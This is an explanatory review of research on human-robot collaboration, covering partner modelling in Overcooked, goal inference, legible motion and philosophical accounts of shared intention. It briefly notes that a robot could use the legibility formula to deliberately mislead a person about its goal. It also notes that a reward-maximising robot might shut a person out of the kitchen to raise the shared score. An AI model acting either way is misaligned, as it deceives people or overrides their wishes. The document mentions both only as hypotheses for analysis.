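Zhang and colleagues then tested whether $z_t$ contains information about the partner. They trained a linear classifier to tell from $z_t$ whether the agent was playing with an early, middle or late version of a partner. The classifier did better than chance, and its accuracy increased as the game went on. When they ran the same test on an agent trained with Jha and colleagues' method, accuracy did not increase during the game. The two agents differ in both their practice partners and the prediction task, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

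The classifier's results were also plausible for people. Participants it classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, although the relationship was loose. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because skilled players are easier to predict.

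The agent's behaviour also depends on the partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the upper pot has two onions and the nearer pot has one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot, which is quicker if the partner then adds the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. Across all five layouts, the agent's choices in the same situation varied with the partner's training stage by more than chance would explain.

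Zhang and colleagues point out that $z_t$ captures general skill more than what a particular partner is about to do. From it, a kitchen robot might learn that Ana is a confident cook but not that she is about to open the oven. The results also don't establish that the agent adjusts because of the numbers given to the classifier, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its decisions.

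### Coordination, or familiarity with the kitchen?

When two agents from separate training runs fail together, they may have incompatible conventions, or one may have led the other into a situation it never saw in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the second cause explains most of these failures in Overcooked.

They illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob could guess correctly with any Alice. But in self-play, Alice settles on a few buttons and Bob learns only the bulbs they light, so he fails with a new Alice. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random succeeds with every partner. The players have no convention to agree on, so the first Bob's failure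 is due entirely to unfamiliar states.

Gessler and colleagues then tested the idea in Overcooked. They let ten self-play agents play one another, saved every tenth state and used these states as starting points for more self-play. Each agent saw situations that the others produce, but never trained with any of them. The table gives the gap between an agent's average score with its own copy and with the others:

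| Layout | Ordinary self-play | With the extra starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

Two of the standard kitchen layouts barely test coordination between separately trained agents, and familiarity with more states nearly closes the gap in a third. In the other two, the agents also did much better with unfamiliar partners, but substantial gaps remained. Gessler and colleagues say that their procedure nearly closes the gap on every layout, but that claim is too strong because a 71-point gap remained in Coordination Ring. The procedure is also more useful for diagnosing the problem than for training a robot, because the starting states came from games with the same agents later used as test partners.

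Several other results fit their explanation. Jha and colleagues improved cooperation with people by varying only the kitchen. The early versions in fictitious co-play, which helped a lot, probably create many messy situations. Unfamiliarity may also partly explain the tomato example, since an agent whose partners all cooked onions would rarely have seen a pot with tomatoes in it.

But the newest results are hard to explain by familiarity with states alone. Zhang and colleagues found that even though their practice partners had all trained across many kitchens, they had developed incompatible conventions. In the same corner of Coordination Ring, some tended to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. The final agent, which had practised with both kinds of partner, did better with people than the agent trained by varying kitchens alone, though the prediction task may account for some of that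 lead. On balance, familiarity with states seems to explain a large part of the older Overcooked scores, while practice with different partners adds a benefit that training in more kitchens doesn't.

The variety in training partners' actions is a poor guide to how much those partners add to training. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each pool behaved in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour. CoMeDi's pool scored 0.43, fictitious co-play's scored 0.31 and Zhang and colleagues' own scored 0.30, yet the agent trained with this last pool did best with people. Sarkar and colleagues had already warned that differences in action may not matter to a partner.

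These results don't show what happens when one partner knows something the other doesn't, because in the original game both cooks see everything. Each can work out a good plan from the current state, and they clash only if they choose different plans. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which a cook sees only nearby squares and may not know the recipe, which it might have to learn from its partner's signals or by watching what she cooks. Familiarity with many states was not enough in these kitchens. Existing methods struggled with many of them, most of all when the two cooks had to work out a way of signalling during the game. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested their agent on this version and name it as a next step.

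### What a grid kitchen leaves out

Zhang and colleagues motivate their work with a household robot that could do the dishes. Overcooked leaves out much of what that robot would face. The game gives the agent the exact position of every onion and cook, and the agent's actions work as intended, whereas Ana's robot has to judge from a camera where her hands are, and the plate may slip.

In the game, two cooks can bump into each other repeatedly and lose only time. The stubborn agents in Coordination Ring kept bumping into people and waited for them to give way. A robot arm can't do this, because it might hurt someone. The game also has no equivalent of a person pushing the arm to correct it. The cooks also can't speak, point or look at what they are about to pick up, so the agents have had no practice with the signals people would normally use to avoid a collision.

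The two cooks in the game are also equally capable, so either can take over the other's task partway through, and a good agent can fill whichever role is free. Ana and the robot each have jobs they can't hand to the other. Dividing the work at the sink therefore depends on what each of them can do. The robot may misjudge this, an error that can't arise in a game where every player has the same six actions.

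The training in Cross-Environment Co-Play would be difficult to repeat with physical robots and human partners. Each agent played 3 billion steps. At ten steps a second, a robot would need about nine and a half years of nonstop practice, with a human partner present throughout. It would therefore have to practise in simulation, and its simulated partners would need realistic bodies as well as varied habits.

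## How partners predict each other during a task

Even a well-trained robot has to work out what Ana is doing this evening. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to predict the next state of the kitchen, and it learned roughly how skilled its partner was but less about what that partner would do next. Ana also has to predict the robot. If she can't tell which cup it is reaching for, she doesn't know which one to leave alone.

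### Adding up the evidence

Each of Ana's actions is evidence about her goal. As with the soup, the robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For each goal $g$, it multiplies its current belief $b(g)$ by the probability that she would act this way if $g$ were her goal, then rescales the results so that the new beliefs $b'(g)$ add up to 1.

Suppose she is making either a salad or a stew, and the robot starts with even odds. She then makes three movements, each twice as likely if she is making the salad. Each movement doubles the odds:

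$$\frac{b'(\text{salad})}{b'(\text{stew})} = 1 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$$

The probability of salad is therefore 8/9, or about 89 percent. A movement that is equally likely under both goals, such as fetching a tomato, doesn't change the odds.

Multiplying like this assumes that each movement is new evidence. A robot that counted three camera images of one reach as three movements would be far too confident in its belief. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) had a related problem in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, where a robot arm updated its belief 30 times a second. Its belief changed too easily when it predicted the person's next wrist position from her exact last one, so they had to make the prediction looser.

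### When she changes her mind

The rule above also assumes that the goal stays the same. After ten salad-like movements, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of salad. If Ana then decides to make stew, she has to make ten stew-like movements before the odds are even again.

The usual remedy is to allow for a change of mind before each new observation. If she keeps her goal with probability $\kappa$ and there are only two goals, the belief first becomes

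$$b^-(g) = \kappa\, b(g) + (1-\kappa)\,\big(1 - b(g)\big)$$

and Bayes' rule then applies to $b^-$. With $\kappa = 0.9$, the belief in salad levels off at about 90 percent however many salad-like movements she makes, and two stew-like movements bring it just below half. The right $\kappa$ depends on how often the robot updates. Huang and colleagues used 0.99, which sounds cautious, but at 30 updates a second it amounts to expecting a change about every three seconds.

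This remedy makes the robot forget everything at the same rate, although some of what Ana did before the change may still matter. If she switches from a smoothie to a parfait, she can still use the yogurt on the counter but no longer needs the blender.

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tries to keep the useful part of the history. The robot has a list of 30 recipes and many valid ways of carrying out each one. It keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe, and adds every new action to all of them. It assumes she hasn't switched recipes as long as one subset still fits a recipe, and concludes that she has when none does. It then drops past actions, starting with those that the fewest recipes use, until the remaining ones fit some recipe together with her latest action. It keeps up to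 three of these reduced subsets, plans ahead for each, and picks the action that does best across all of them.

The simulations covered all 870 ways of starting one recipe and finishing another. Some simulated people never switched, some switched once at a random point, and some switched and made mistakes on 10 percent of their steps. The main baseline was a filter like the one above, which relied mostly on recent actions. When the person never switched, both methods identified the right recipe at about the same time. After a switch, the new method identified it faster and the pair wasted fewer steps.

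They also tried both methods once on a physical arm, with one of the researchers as the cook. The cook began a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait by pouring yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The new method soon detected the change, while the filter didn't recover until the last step. A single trial with one of the researchers is only an illustration. The human and robot also had to take turns, and neither could wait or repeat an action. Those rules make a change of mind easier to detect than it would be at home, where Ana may stop halfway through a recipe to answer the phone.

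### Intentions at more than one level

Ana can also change how she wants to work with the robot without changing what she is making. If she moves her hand towards the robot's gripper, she may want to guide the arm, or she may be reaching past it for a bowl.

Huang and colleagues built a robot that keeps a belief about both questions. In their task, a person lined up pairs of parts at several places on a table, and the arm pressed each pair together. The lower level of the belief covers where she is reaching. The upper level covers whether she is working on her own or wants to take hold of the arm and correct it. To get the probability of a lower-level intention, the robot multiplies down the levels:

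$$P(g^{\text{low}} \mid x) = P(g^{\text{low}} \mid x, g^{\text{high}})\; P(g^{\text{high}} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is everything the robot has observed. If the robot is 90 percent sure she is working on her own and, if so, 80 percent sure she is reaching for the third pair of parts, its belief in the third pair is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent.

Once the robot has been more than 90 percent sure for half a second that its human partner wants to guide it, the arm stops avoiding her hand and moves towards it. The robot then checks whether her hand keeps coming. If the hand turns towards one of the parts, the arm backs away and returns to its own work.

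Ten people used four versions of the system, six times each:

| System | Time | Failed assemblies per run | Average force by the person | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Felt safety (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot works alongside, no guiding | 103 s | 1.84 | – | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Person guides the arm throughout | 64 s | 0 | 9.4 N | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Two levels of intention | 171 s | 0 | 1.3 N | 3.4 | 3.4 |
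| Two levels plus the check | 167 s | 0 | 1.0 N | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Tracking people's intentions saved them effort, but they took over two and a half times as long with the full system as when they guided the arm themselves, partly because the arm moved at 30 percent of its top speed near them. The check seems to have helped, since people rated the robot 4.7 with it and 3.7 without it for recognising how they wanted to interact. But they didn't feel safest with the system that best recognised their intentions. One participant felt fairly safe with the hand-guided arm because it never moved on its own, and another was uneasy with a robot that sometimes avoided her and sometimes approached.

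The underlying model assumes that the person chooses her goals regardless of what the robot does. This assumption fits the task poorly. People took hold of the robot's arm mainly because it had just failed to press a part in, and the experimenters caused such failures on purpose by adding random errors to the arm's aim. A better model would predict that the person will reach for the arm right after a failed push.

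### Words and actions together

Ana could also say what she wants, but "something healthy" fits dozens of meals, and she may not have decided on the details. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) interpret a person's words and actions in light of each other. A language model proposes meals that fit both and revises the list as the person works. It also scores the robot's possible actions by how well they suit those meals and the person's stated preferences, and the robot uses the scores to plan a few steps ahead.

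The robot may also ask a question. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy $H(g) = -\sum_g p(g) \log p(g)$, and asks when

$$H(g) > C_q(t)\, \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of meals it is considering and $C_q(t)$ is the cost of interrupting her. This cost is high just after a question and then falls. Since $\log n$ is the entropy when all $n$ meals are equally likely, the rule compares the cost with the share of that maximum that remains. Suppose there are four candidates and the robot has narrowed them down to two equally likely ones. Half the maximum uncertainty remains, so the robot keeps quiet while the cost is 0.6 and asks once it drops below 0.5. It chooses the question whose answers would leave the least uncertainty on average, such as whether she will use the pan or the bowl.

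In 967 simulated meals of about 23 steps each, the robot made an average of 4.9 mistaken moves per meal when it asked no questions. A language model on its own, a method that used only actions, and one that used only dialogue averaged between 11.4 and 13.4. When the robot could ask questions, it asked about two per meal, and its mistakes fell to 4.1 with a small language model and 3.1 with a larger one.

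Without questions, the robot's top guess about the meal was right 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 56.7 percent for the dialogue-only method, yet the robot made about a third as many mistakes. Better guesses therefore don't explain most of this gain. The robot could evidently be quite helpful while still unsure of the meal, because the right one was nearly always among its top three guesses and it favoured actions that suited several meals. The dialogue-only method, as adapted for this comparison, acted on its best guess without looking ahead.

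Some of this study's figures are inconsistent. When the robot could ask questions, it reportedly made its last wrong guess within the first 6 to 7 percent of the meal, but its top guess was wrong in more than a fifth of all steps. The counts of mistakes don't depend on when the last wrong guess occurred.

Most of the remaining difficulty came from not giving the robot a fixed list of meals. When it had all 30 recipes and stored examples of how to make them, it averaged 0.12 mistakes without asking questions and none when it asked them. In three trials on a physical arm with colleagues from the lab, it took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, which is a long wait for a human partner in the middle of cooking.

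### Leaving her the telling choice

A question interrupts Ana, whereas the robot's own share of the work need not. The most recent study in this line, from September 2026, uses that work to draw out information. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for "critical decision points", situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. They score a situation $s$, with history $\mathcal{H}$, by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

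$$M(s, \mathcal{H}) = \sum_{i < j} D\big(\bar\pi_i(a^H \mid s, \mathcal{H}),\; \bar\pi_j(a^H \mid s, \mathcal{H})\big)$$

Here $\bar\pi_i$ gives the probability of each human action under goal $i$, averaged over many ways of pursuing that goal, and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are.

Suppose the kale is on the counter between a bowl and a pan. Someone making salad puts it in the bowl 90 percent of the time and in the pan 10 percent of the time, and someone making stew does the reverse. If $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, then $M = \tfrac12(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8$. If both cooks would fetch a tomato next, $M = 0$. Seeing Ana put the kale in the bowl multiplies the odds of salad by nine, so this one action gives the robot more evidence than the three movements in the earlier example combined.

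The robot looks several turns ahead. It favours work that many recipes need, and plans in which Ana's next action would help show which recipe she is making. In the salad example, it fetches the last of the shared ingredients and doesn't put anything in the bowl or the pan. Once the shared work is finished, Ana's next step has to be one that fewer recipes share.

In simulation, with 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, this method added 0.70 unnecessary steps per meal. A method that maximised information at each step added 7.02, an earlier version of the group's approach that ignored history added 9.46, and a method that inferred goals without trying to draw them out added 11.0. Both parts of the objective were necessary. A robot that only did generally useful work guessed the recipe well but drifted from the task, while one that only sought to change its belief wasted less effort but guessed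 poorly.

The size of the lead depends partly on how the methods were compared. One rival method came from driving research and another was designed for partners who act at the same time, so Ghose and colleagues had to adapt both to a kitchen task in which partners take turns. Their simulated people also had a fixed goal and always took the next step in the recipe. Ana might instead wait to see what the robot does, especially if she notices that it keeps leaving the decisions to her. The two physical demonstrations, with one of the researchers as the cook, took one and three extra steps, compared with seven to ten for the other methods.

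The group applied the same idea to hide-and-seek. The robot tries to steer the hider into situations that reveal her plan, so this approach, unlike the teaching described earlier, doesn't depend on her wanting the robot to know it.

### What the robot's movement tells her

Ana makes the same kind of inference about the robot. If it reaches for one of two cups, she wants to know which one before it gets there. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two properties of movement that people easily confuse. A movement is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the movement.

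Both definitions assume that people expect a robot to be efficient. Let $C[\xi]$ be the cost of a path $\xi$, such as its length. A path is then more predictable the cheaper it is:

$$\text{predictability}(\xi) = \exp\big(-C[\xi]\big)$$

For legibility, imagine that Ana has seen the hand move from its starting point $S$ to a point $Q$. She asks how efficient that would be as the beginning of a reach for each possible goal $G$:

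$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp\big(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\big)}{\exp\big(-V_G(S)\big)}\, P(G)$$

$V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$. The numerator covers the path so far plus the best way to finish, and the denominator covers the best path from the start. Legibility is the average probability she gives to the robot's true goal $G_R$ over the whole movement of length $T$, with more weight on the early part:

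$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P\big(G_R \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)}\big)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

Now put two cups 40 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot wants the right-hand cup, Ana thinks the two are equally likely, and each 10 cm of movement costs one unit. The direct path is about 41 cm long. When the hand is 20 cm forward, it is 5 cm to the right. From there it has 2.06 units to go to the right-hand cup and 2.5 to the left-hand one. The cost of the path so far is the same for both cups and cancels out, as does the cost from the start, so

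$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{-2.06}}{e^{-2.06} + e^{-2.5}} \approx 0.61$$

If the hand swings wider, so that it is 15 cm to the right when it is 20 cm forward, it still has 2.06 units to go to the right-hand cup but 3.2 to the left-hand one:

| Path | Length | Ana's belief in the right-hand cup, 20 cm forward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41 cm | 61% |
| Swung to the right | 46 cm | 76% |

No single movement is both the most predictable and the most legible, because the direct path is more predictable than the wider one but less legible. The wider path's exaggeration results from the formula, though nobody specified it. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* notes that exaggeration was also one of the principles Disney's animators used.

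The further the hand swings to the right, the more likely the formula rates the right-hand cup over the left-hand one, but a person will at some point wonder whether the robot is reaching for a cup at all. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how far the path may depart from the expected one. When they tested the movements on people new to the robot, exaggeration within the limit made the goal significantly easier to recognise. Beyond the limit, people found the movement confusing and were significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

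A robot can also use the formula to mislead Ana by choosing the path that makes her most confident about the wrong cup. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), extends the mathematics to deception and gestures.

### From watching to working together

In the 2013 tests, people watched a movement and guessed its goal. The results supported the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict. But nothing these people had to do next depended on the guess, so the tests couldn't show whether an earlier guess is worth a longer reach.

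In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had people work with a robot whose movement was legible, predictable or purely functional. Functional movement only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. Collaboration was more fluent with legible than with predictable movement. Functional movement could disrupt coordination, which made the pair less efficient and gave people a worse opinion of working with the robot.

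When the observers became partners, the value of a robot's movement depended on what they could do with the information it gave them. If Ana knows half a second earlier that the robot is bringing the blue cup, she can start on the tea half a second earlier. A reach she can't read delays her, because she has to wait or undo work she began on a wrong guess. A motion planner that scores only the robot's own path doesn't account for either effect.

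The result doesn't support exaggerated movement in every situation. If Ana has just asked for the blue cup, she already knows the goal, and a wide swing only delays the cup. Predictable movement is presumably better then, because she already expects a certain motion and the robot can match it. To choose between exaggerated and predictable movement, the robot would need information about what she already knows, which neither formula includes.

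### A robot that infers and explains

A robot's movement can show Ana which cup it is reaching for but not why. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which robots learn what the user cares about and tell her what they have concluded so far. The robots were three software scouts in a browser game. They had to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles, and along the way they could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore, or collect resources. Each player received percentages for how much these four aims mattered, which the scouts couldn't see.

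In each round, every scout proposed a route and the player accepted or rejected it. The scouts interpreted the replies in two ways. Taken literally, an accepted route is probably one that serves the player's aims better than leaving it out would. But a cooperative player also chooses replies for their effect on the scouts. If $\bar\theta$ is the scouts' current estimate of the percentages, $\theta^*$ is the truth, and a reply $m$ would shift the estimate by $\eta\, g(m)$, the model gives that reply the probability

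$$q(m \mid \bar\theta, \theta^*) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta \,\big\lVert \bar\theta + \eta\, g(m) - \theta^* \big\rVert^2\Big)$$

Suppose the scouts estimate the weight on saving time at 50 percent and the true weight is 80 percent. If accepting a route would move the estimate to 60 and rejecting it would move it to 40, a player who is teaching should accept. The scouts don't know the true weights, $\theta^*$, so they use their literal estimate instead, then take a further step in the direction that distinguishes the player's reply from the others she could have given.

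Yuan and colleagues had the scouts propose the routes that currently looked best to them rather than the most informative ones. The most informative proposal is often the one the scouts are least sure about, and a player who keeps seeing doubtful plans may decide that the scouts are incompetent. The player can still see what the scouts have got wrong if, for example, all three routes avoid suspicious devices that she thinks matter.

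The researchers randomly assigned players to one of three versions of the game and analysed data from 135 players, 45 per version. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a sentence about each route's main benefit. The third saw a fuller account of the benefits and drawbacks, and of how the scouts' estimate was changing. The scouts learned in the same way in all three versions.

Yuan and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the scouts' estimated ranking of aims matched the true one. Tau is 1 if two rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones, which means, ignoring ties, that the scouts put about 60, 70 and 75 percent of the pairs of aims in the right order. The groups already differed a quarter of the way through the game. The scouts' learning method was the same throughout,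 so the difference must have come from what people told them, because people give better feedback when they can see what the robot is trying to do.

The players also estimated what the scouts currently believed. Players who saw only the routes did not improve at this during the game, while those who saw full explanations were more accurate than both other groups from the halfway point on. But the scouts did not learn these players' values significantly better than those of players who saw short explanations. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have been too much for players to use, or that it couldn't help because they had only eight possible replies per round. Full explanations also raised the average playing time from about 22 minutes to 32.

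The groups didn't differ in how much they trusted the scouts. Players may have had little reason for distrust, since the scouts always reached their destination. Yuan and colleagues left the effect on the team's performance for later work. The players were students pursuing assigned percentages, which presumably made them more consistent than Ana would be about her own kitchen. They also couldn't enter the map, so their role was closer to a commander's than to that of a person working at the next counter.

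The newer systems in this section mainly improve how the robot predicts the person. Unlike the scouts, they can follow a changing goal and an open-ended list of goals. They reveal less to the person about the robot's beliefs, and mostly as a by-product. The arm in the assembly study shows that it has detected the person by moving towards her hand, and the question about the pan or the bowl shows that the robot is still considering two kinds of meal. But Ghose and colleagues choose that question for what the robot will learn from the answer, and they leave how people perceive such questions to future research. None of these newer studies repeats the test in which the player had to estimate the robot's belief.

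### I predict that you predict

If Ana's behaviour depends on what she expects from the robot, the robot has to predict her expectations. Those depend on what she thinks it expects of her, and so on. Yuan and colleagues note that this reasoning could continue indefinitely or until it reaches a fixed point, where another round changes nothing. In the paperclip game, it reaches one almost at once, because the robot's best replies stay the same after the human adjusts to the robot.

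A robot that has to act within seconds can't count on this, so designers stop the regress by making one of the partners simpler than she really is. They differ in where they stop:

| System | What the robot assumes about the person | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' assembly arm | She picks her goals on her own | Her goals may be a response to the robot |
| Ghose and colleagues' robot that seeks out decision points | She reacts to the state of the kitchen and what has happened so far | She may notice that it is steering her |
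| Legible movement | She reads each reach as an efficient one | She may learn that the robot exaggerates |
| Yuan and colleagues' scouts | She teaches robots that take her replies literally | She may know that they expect to be taught |

Each of these assumptions can become false as the person gains experience. Suppose Ana notices after a week that the robot always swings wide to the right when reaching for the right-hand cup. A straight reach towards that cup may then puzzle her, although the original formula treats it as mild evidence for the right-hand cup. The robot could allow for this by modelling Ana as expecting exaggeration, but that model would be wrong if she had not noticed the pattern.

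Adding levels of reasoning therefore doesn't always help. In Milli and Dragan's results, the robot that expected to be taught did worst with people who weren't teaching. Yuan and colleagues stop where they do partly because they think a person can manage that much reasoning. Stopping early at least keeps the robot's mistakes simple enough for Ana to correct.

Sometimes another level of prediction only reverses what each partner decides to do. Ana and the robot both reach for the pan. If each predicts that the other will take it, both draw back. If each then predicts that the other will draw back, both reach again. Better models of each other won't end this cycle, but a commitment about who takes the pan would.

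## What a shared intention adds to prediction

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that acting together requires more than responding to what one expects the other to do. In an example he takes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, two strangers walk side by side along a crowded pavement without touching. Each leaves room for the other's bag and slows down where the pavement narrows. Even if each also predicts every step the other takes, they aren't taking a walk together.

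Prediction and shared intention lead to different responses when someone does something unexpected. If one stranger turns into a shop, the other revises her prediction and walks on, whereas a friend who is out for a walk with someone waits or asks what is going on. In Ana's kitchen, a robot may leave the pan alone because it has learned that she usually takes it. If she doesn't take it one evening, the robot's prediction was wrong, but she hasn't broken a commitment.

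### Plans that interlock

Bratman introduced the term "shared cooperative activity" in 1992. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists the three features of such activity as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. The strangers have only mutual responsiveness.

Bratman tries to build the other two from the ordinary intentions of individuals. He thinks of an intention as part of a plan. If I plan to visit my sister in Boston next month, I need to buy a ticket, I can't also buy one to Paris for the same dates, and I can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. Without new information, I also have reason not to reopen the question. In the 2022 paper, two people share an intention to travel to Boston if five conditions hold:

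- Each intends that the two of them travel there.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of a car.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
- Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal.
- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

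Mutual support then follows from the shared intention, without a separate duty to help. If I intend that *we* travel and you can't manage your luggage, carrying your bag is a means to something I intend, so leaving you to struggle would be bad planning.

Bratman's fourth condition answers the objection that I can't intend what we do because I don't control you. If you will go on as long as I do, my intention helps to settle what both of us do. You may go on because the trip would be no fun alone, because neither of us could board the plane without the other's help, or because we exchanged promises.

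He claims only that the five conditions are sufficient, and allows that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same function. So the account doesn't require a robot to have intentions just like Ana's, but the robot would need states that play the same part in its planning.

### The right to complain

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) says this leaves out something essential. Suppose Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José stops. Marta can demand that he go on, or rebuke him for stopping, and it isn't obvious that a bystander could do either. Unless they had some other understanding, José also needs Marta's agreement to go home without fault, and just announcing that he is leaving isn't enough.

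Gilbert explains this with the idea of a joint commitment. Marta and José each openly express that they are ready to commit to a goal together, and both know they have done so. Each is then bound to act so that together they behave as a single person with that goal would. Because they made the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone, and each has the standing to demand that the other keep to it.

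On Gilbert's account, Marta and José could be walking to the bank together even if each secretly hoped to abandon the trip, Marta by starting a quarrel and José by complaining about his knee. They would not meet Bratman's conditions, because neither intends that they reach the bank. Bratman's account seems better at explaining why people's movements fit together, since secret plans to stop would more naturally explain why the walk broke down. Gilbert's is better at explaining why either of them would have a grievance.

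Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but thinks these need a separate justification. He asks what two people owe each other if their joint activity is torture, or if one of them coerced the other into it. The torture case is a weak objection to Gilbert, who says the obligations she means aren't moral ones and the parties may be morally required to break them. Bratman's example of a string quartet is harder for her to answer. Its members all insist that they have no obligations to one another, but they could still play beautifully, each adjusting to the others because each intends that they play the piece together.

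Computer scientists needed an account they could turn into programs. In *Teamwork* (1991), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque describe a joint goal that team members keep until they all believe, and know that the others believe, that it has been reached, has become impossible or no longer matters. A member who finds this out privately may stop working towards the goal, but takes on a new goal of telling the others. In *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996), Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus develop SharedPlans, in which a group agrees on an outline of how to do something and fills in the details as it goes. Members plan their own parts and also intend that the others succeed at theirs.

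### What a common reward supplies

Unlike the strangers on the pavement, the players in an assistance game share one reward. This gives them some of what these accounts require:

| Condition | In an assistance game |
|---|---|
| Both aim at the joint outcome | Yes, because both receive the same reward |
| Each helps the other with her part | Yes, whenever helping raises the reward |
| The outcome comes about partly through the other's intention | Only if Ana's preferences include taking part |
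| Detailed plans fit together | Yes in an optimal pair of policies, but two separate agents may not arrive at such a pair |
| Each continues only if the other does | No, the shared reward lasts for the whole game whatever either player does |
| Matters are out in the open | The rules and both players' actions are, but Ana's preferences aren't |
| Neither drops out without the other's agreement | No |
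| Each tells the other when a goal is reached or hopeless | Only when the message is worth its cost |

The third condition resembles the car boot example, but in a home. If the robot clears up faster alone, it may raise the shared score by shutting Ana out of the kitchen. Only a reward function that includes her wish to take part prevents this, and the robot must have learned that she has this wish.

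Agreements are also hard to represent. In the assistance game, an optimal robot needs only the current state and its belief about $\theta$ to choose its action. If Ana and the robot agreed at the start of the evening that the robot would do the pans, neither the state nor the belief includes that agreement. The designer can add it to the state, but it then affects the robot's choice only through its effect on what Ana does, unless the reward also penalises breaking it. A plan in Bratman's sense does more than this, because it gives the planner a reason not to reconsider.

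A numerical example can test the last condition. Suppose the robot has agreed to run hot water for the knives and finds that the boiler is off. Telling Ana loses the pair 1 point because it interrupts her. If the robot says nothing and she doesn't notice the problem in time, the pair loses 10. A robot that maximises the shared reward should tell her only if it estimates more than a 10 percent chance that she won't notice. If it estimates 5 percent, it keeps quiet and expects to lose half a point. If the true chance is 40 percent, keeping quiet loses 4 points on average. Cohen and Levesque's team member would report the problem whatever its estimate, so an error in its model of Ana wouldn't matter here.

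The maximising robot would also speak up if it had a correct model of Ana, since 4 is more than 1. Good prediction and a shared reward could therefore achieve some of what a commitment does.

### How little might be enough

Some psychologists doubt that people themselves need such elaborate intentions. *Intentional joint agency* (2013) points out that the standard accounts usually presuppose demanding skills in reasoning about other minds, yet young children seem to cooperate intentionally long before they master them. Bratman replies that the contents of the intentions he describes may be only implicit. A person might just think "we're doing this" and tend to get annoyed when she fails to support the other's part.

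Natalie Sebanz, Günther Knoblich, Cordula Vesper and other psychologists go further, arguing that much joint action requires only that each person represents the joint task and her own part in it, tracks its progress, and predicts what the other will do. People can also make themselves easier to predict, much as a robot does with a legible reach. These abilities may be enough for two people to carry a table through a doorway.

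Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, built software agents that come close to this minimal view, although they didn't present the agents as a test of it. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, has agents work out who is doing what without talking or having trained together. The agents cook in a small grid kitchen like the one in Overcooked. They all know the recipe, which consists of sub-tasks such as chopping a tomato or putting lettuce on a plate.

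Each agent keeps a belief over allocations, where an allocation $k$ assigns a sub-task $k(i)$ to every agent $i$. Two agents may have the same sub-task, in which case they do it together. After each step, the agent updates this belief from what everyone did:

$$P(k \mid h) \propto P(k) \prod_{t} \prod_{i} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{k(i)}(s_t, a^i_t)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, and $Q_{k(i)}$ measures how useful agent $i$'s action was for the sub-task $k$ assigns to that agent. The starting belief $P(k)$ gives higher probability to allocations with quick sub-tasks and excludes any sub-task that can't begin yet.

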